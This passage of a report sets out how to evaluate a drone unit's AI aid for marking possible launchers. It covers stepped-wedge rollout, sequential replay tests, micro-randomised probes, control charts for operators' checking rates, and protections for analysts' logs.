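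Hiding the marks is uncomfortably close to withholding cues. The justification is that nobody yet knows whether the marks on this footage are worth attention, and it gets weaker every month. A reviewer who finds a real launcher among the hidden marks should report it at once, even though this makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### The first three crews

In month 3, three randomly chosen crews start seeing the cues. Their 15 analysts also take replay tests that include cues known to be wrong.

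Suppose the force can accept a miss rate of 20 per cent in these tests but not 40 per cent. A standard sequential test keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each miss adds ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) = 0.69, and each catch subtracts 0.29. Testers halt the release if the total reaches 2.77 and approve it if the total falls to −1.56. From zero, four misses in a row are enough to halt it, and six catches in a row are enough to approve it. The rule has roughly a 5 per cent chance of halting a release when the true miss rate is 20 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of approving one when it is 40 per cent. Reaching a decision usually takes 15 to 20 results, so most analysts would take one or two tests.

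### Releasing the aid in random order

The other nine crews get the aid three at a time, in an order testers draw at random. This is a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every group starts without the intervention, switches to it at a random step and never switches back (Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard, 2019, *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*). In the table, 0 means the aid is still hidden, and the other numbers give the crew's month of use.

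| Crews | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (3 crews) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group B (3 crews) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Group C (3 crews) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Group D (3 crews) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A Saudi hospital trial called SCREEN used nearly the same plan. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) describes an electronic alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The alert used a simple clinical score rather than AI. It ran hidden in 45 wards at first, and every two months the researchers revealed it in five more of them. The trial covered 60,000 adults, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Screening significantly lowered deaths in hospital within 90 days, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted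 to hospital wards* (2024). The wards received training and feedback along with the alert, so the trial can't show the effect of the alert alone.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial of AI under way in four Korean hospitals, with results due in 2027. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes another planned across Brazil, in which whole cities switch to using the AI at each step.

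The random order separates the effect of the aid from other changes over time. Suppose all 12 crews check 70 per cent of marked clips in month 2. In month 3 the unit moves to easier terrain, and checking falls to 60 per cent in the nine crews without the aid and 50 per cent in group A, which has the aid. Comparing group A's rates before and after would suggest that the aid reduced checking by 20 points, but comparing group A with the other crews in month 3 puts the reduction at 10 points.

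### Why time since first use needs its own term

A model for the whole table is

checking rate = crew's usual level + effect of the month + δ(*s*) + noise

where *s* is the number of months since the crew first saw the cues and δ(*s*) is the aid's effect after that much use. Many analyses replace δ(*s*) with a single number, which assumes that the full effect arrives at once and stays the same. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* gives two reasons to doubt this: staff may forget their training, or they may improve with practice.

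The mistake can reverse the answer. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, proved that the single number is a weighted sum of the effects at each length of use, and that some of the weights can be negative. If lasting differences between crews make up half of the variation in their monthly averages, the weights for this design are 0.90, 0.30, −0.05 and −0.15. Suppose the aid doesn't change checking in a crew's first month of use, then lowers it by 5, 15 and 30 points in the next three. The single-number model gives

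0.90 × 0 + 0.30 × (−5) − 0.05 × (−15) − 0.15 × (−30) = +3.75

The commander would conclude that the aid had raised checking by nearly 4 points, when on average it had lowered checking by 12.5. The model makes this error because it compares crews that have just received the aid with crews that already have it. If the experienced crews have begun to check less, the new crews will seem careful by comparison.

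Estimating δ(*s*) properly takes more data. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, found that the sample commonly has to be 1.5 to 3 times as large. Late effects need the largest samples. In a design with eight steps, they needed six people per group and period to estimate the effect in the first period of use, and 36 to estimate it in the sixth. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, point out that effects can also change with calendar time. A software update that reaches every crew in month 5 could cause such a change.

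The stepped wedge is therefore weakest at measuring what happens after months of use, which matters most here. *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (2026) cites a comparison in which the stepped wedge was the best design for estimating the first effect, but a parallel design with a baseline was usually better for long-term effects. In a parallel design, some groups get the intervention and others go without throughout. A force that mainly wants to know about month six should give the aid to six crews and hide it from the other six until then, though few commanders would agree to that.

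The wedge allows one useful comparison for reliance. In month 6 every crew has the aid, but group A has used it for four months and group D for one, with the same weather and the same software. But if crews' averages normally differ with a standard deviation of 8 points, comparing three crews with three leaves an uncertainty of about 18 points either way, so several units would have to run the same schedule and pool their results. More hidden months at the start would also help by measuring each crew's usual level more precisely. Kenny and colleagues found that extra periods at the end add little.

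### Drawing the moment of a probe at random

A supervisor who chooses when to test an analyst will probably choose a quiet moment. A *micro-randomised trial* avoids this by choosing at random, many times for each person.

Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, describe HeartSteps, a phone app that suggested short walks. Five times a day, the app randomly decided whether to send a suggestion, with a 60 per cent chance of sending one, and then counted the person's steps for 30 minutes. It sent nothing if the person might be driving. The trial needed only 37 adults and 42 days, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, and *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a successor that lasts a year. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for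 Therapeutic Skills* (2026) applies the method to training with AI.

In the drone unit, the software could choose at random at five moments in each shift, with a 10 per cent chance of asking a short question, a 10 per cent chance of running a replay test and an 80 per cent chance of doing nothing. Each analyst would get about one probe a day. The results would cover her work across the whole shift, including the hours when she is tired.

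The design also measures whether probes change the behaviour that testers are trying to observe. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, define a *causal excursion effect* for yes-or-no outcomes. For a replay test it would be

ln [chance that she checks the next cue after a test ÷ chance that she checks it after nothing]

Over 60 working days, the unit's 60 analysts would have 18,000 such moments, about 1,800 with a replay test and 14,400 with nothing. Suppose they check the next cue 66 per cent of the time after a test and 60 per cent after nothing. The ratio of the two rates is 1.10, and its natural logarithm is 0.095. The 6-point difference would be uncertain by about 2 points either way, because each analyst contributes hundreds of results. Testers would then leave out the cues just after a probe when they calculate ordinary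 checking rates.

This is the effect of one probe at one moment, within the trial's schedule. Lin and Qian stress that it does not compare always giving a treatment with never giving it, so it can't show how a unit with daily probes differs from a unit with none. They also assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, which is doubtful when a crewmate sees the analyst walk to the replay station. The effect also covers only moments when a probe was allowed. If the force sensibly bans probes while a crew is supporting an attack, the results leave out the moments when errors matter most.

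### Watching the logs without constant alarms

By month 7 every crew has the aid, so no crews without it remain for comparison. Hospitals offer little guidance on this stage, as *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire AI models in routine practice. Factories have long used *control charts*, which plot a measure over time and set a limit that it would rarely cross by chance alone.

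Each crew handles about 1,250 cues a week. Suppose a crew's weekly checking rate has settled at 60 per cent, with a normal standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the rate for a week falls three standard deviations below the usual level, which here means below 48 per cent. With 12 crews, this would produce slightly less than one false alarm a year. A limit of two standard deviations, or 52 per cent, would produce about 14 a year.

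Testers must estimate the 4-point variation in the weekly rate from the logs. If they instead assumed that the 1,250 decisions were independent, they would calculate a variation of only 1.4 points and set the limit at about 56 per cent. Ordinary busy weeks would then cause more than 90 false alarms a year, and people would soon ignore the alarms.

A slow decline can stay above the limit for months. A *cumulative sum chart* catches it sooner by adding up small shortfalls. Each week, the new total is

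last week's total + 60 − this week's rate − 2

or zero if that is negative. The alarm sounds when the total passes 20. If the crew's rate goes 55, 54, 53, 52, 51, the totals are 3, 7, 12, 18 and 25, so the alarm comes in the fifth week, although no single week came near 48. For a lasting fall of 4 points, this chart takes about ten weeks on average and the simple one about 44. It still gives fewer than one false alarm a year across the unit, provided that one week's noise is unrelated to the next week's.

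An alarm should start a review of a random sample of accepted cues and of any changes in the footage, the mission or the software. If operators checked less because the footage got easier, the commander can approve a lower usual level of checking. The software should never recalculate that level automatically from recent months, because the level would then fall along with any decline in checking. Replay tests must also continue, since operators can open the evidence and still miss the error.

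### Access to the logs and protection for operators

The logs would be classified because they show what the drones watched and what the aid failed to detect. Testers with clearances could work with them on the classified network and take out only totals, after a security review. Before it buys the aid, the force should write the testers' access to the logs and the log format into the vendor's contract.

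The testers should also be independent of the vendor and the unit. In SCREEN, a coordinator with no other part in the trial kept the list of which wards came next, and each ward learned its date a month ahead so that staff could train. The Korean trial is a less suitable model because some of its authors work for the company that makes the AI and its protocol has no criteria for stopping. The stated reason for omitting them is that the system poses minimal risk, which a force can't say about an aid that marks targets.

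SCREEN also gave ward managers live figures on how fast staff acknowledged alerts, with a target of 15 minutes for nurses. Similar figures in the drone unit would lead analysts to open footage just to improve their numbers, though the practice may be good management on a ward. Commanders should see results by crew, averaged over enough time that one bad week doesn't point to one of the crew's five members. Someone outside the chain of command should hold the key that links records to names. Nobody should use the study's records for discipline or promotion, except in cases of deliberate wrongdoing, because an analyst who fears punishment will stop reporting the errors she noticed too late.

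A commander legitimately needs to know if one of his analysts is dangerous, and he can find out with a separate qualification test whose consequences everyone knows in advance.

Ethics approval may be simple but still take a long time. Two university boards waived individual consent for *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, a stepped-wedge trial in ten hospitals, because the trial posed minimal risk. But Freeman and colleagues had to postpone a survey about defence organisations while two universities decided whether it was exempt from review.

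### Commanders who refuse, and what it costs

Commanders may accept a trial in which crews receive the aid in random order more easily than one in which some crews never get it. The American veterans' health service used this design, called a stepped wedge, at nine sites. *Partnering with health system operations leadership to develop a controlled implementation trial* notes that it suits cases in which policy or ethics requires everyone to receive the programme.

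A commander must still be free to refuse a start date, ideally before the draw, by listing the months that are impossible for each crew. Testers can then draw from the remaining months. *A participatory and comprehensive intervention to improve violence prevention* did something similar for workplaces that joined late, drawing their start dates from the last three of the four.

Refusals after the draw do more damage. If a commander takes the aid away from crews that are struggling with it, and testers then drop those crews from the analysis, the aid will look better than it is. The SCREEN researchers planned to analyse each ward by its scheduled date, even if the alert had broken down. When the pandemic turned some wards into intensive care units, they excluded those wards for that time and lengthened two of the periods from two months to three. Testers could apply the same rules to a unit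 that gets a new mission halfway through.

There is no well-known case of a military programme using these designs to study its operators' reliance. SCREEN took place in hospitals of the Saudi Ministry of National Guard, but its subjects were patients. Pulantara, Parmanto and Germain (2018), in *Clinical Feasibility of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention App (iREST)*, tested a phone app in a military population that adapts sleep advice to its users. Micro-randomised trials are designed to improve apps of that kind, but sleeping is a very different behaviour from checking cues.

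The programme would need perhaps two or three full-time staff: a reviewer to determine what sampled clips actually show, someone to maintain the logs and a statistician. One-minute probes would take about an hour a day in total across the 60 analysts. The bigger drawback is delay, because group D gets the aid three months after group A. If the instructors can train only three crews a month, some crews have to wait anyway, and choosing the order by lot adds no delay. If they could train everyone in a week, the evaluation itself would cause the delay, and waiting crews would miss launchers that the aid would have found. On SCREEN's original schedule, the last wards waited 18 months for an alert that turned out to reduce deaths, and the plan had no interim analysis that could have ended the wait early. The drone unit should schedule an interim analysis for the end of month 4, with a rule for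 giving the aid to everyone if the benefit is already clear.
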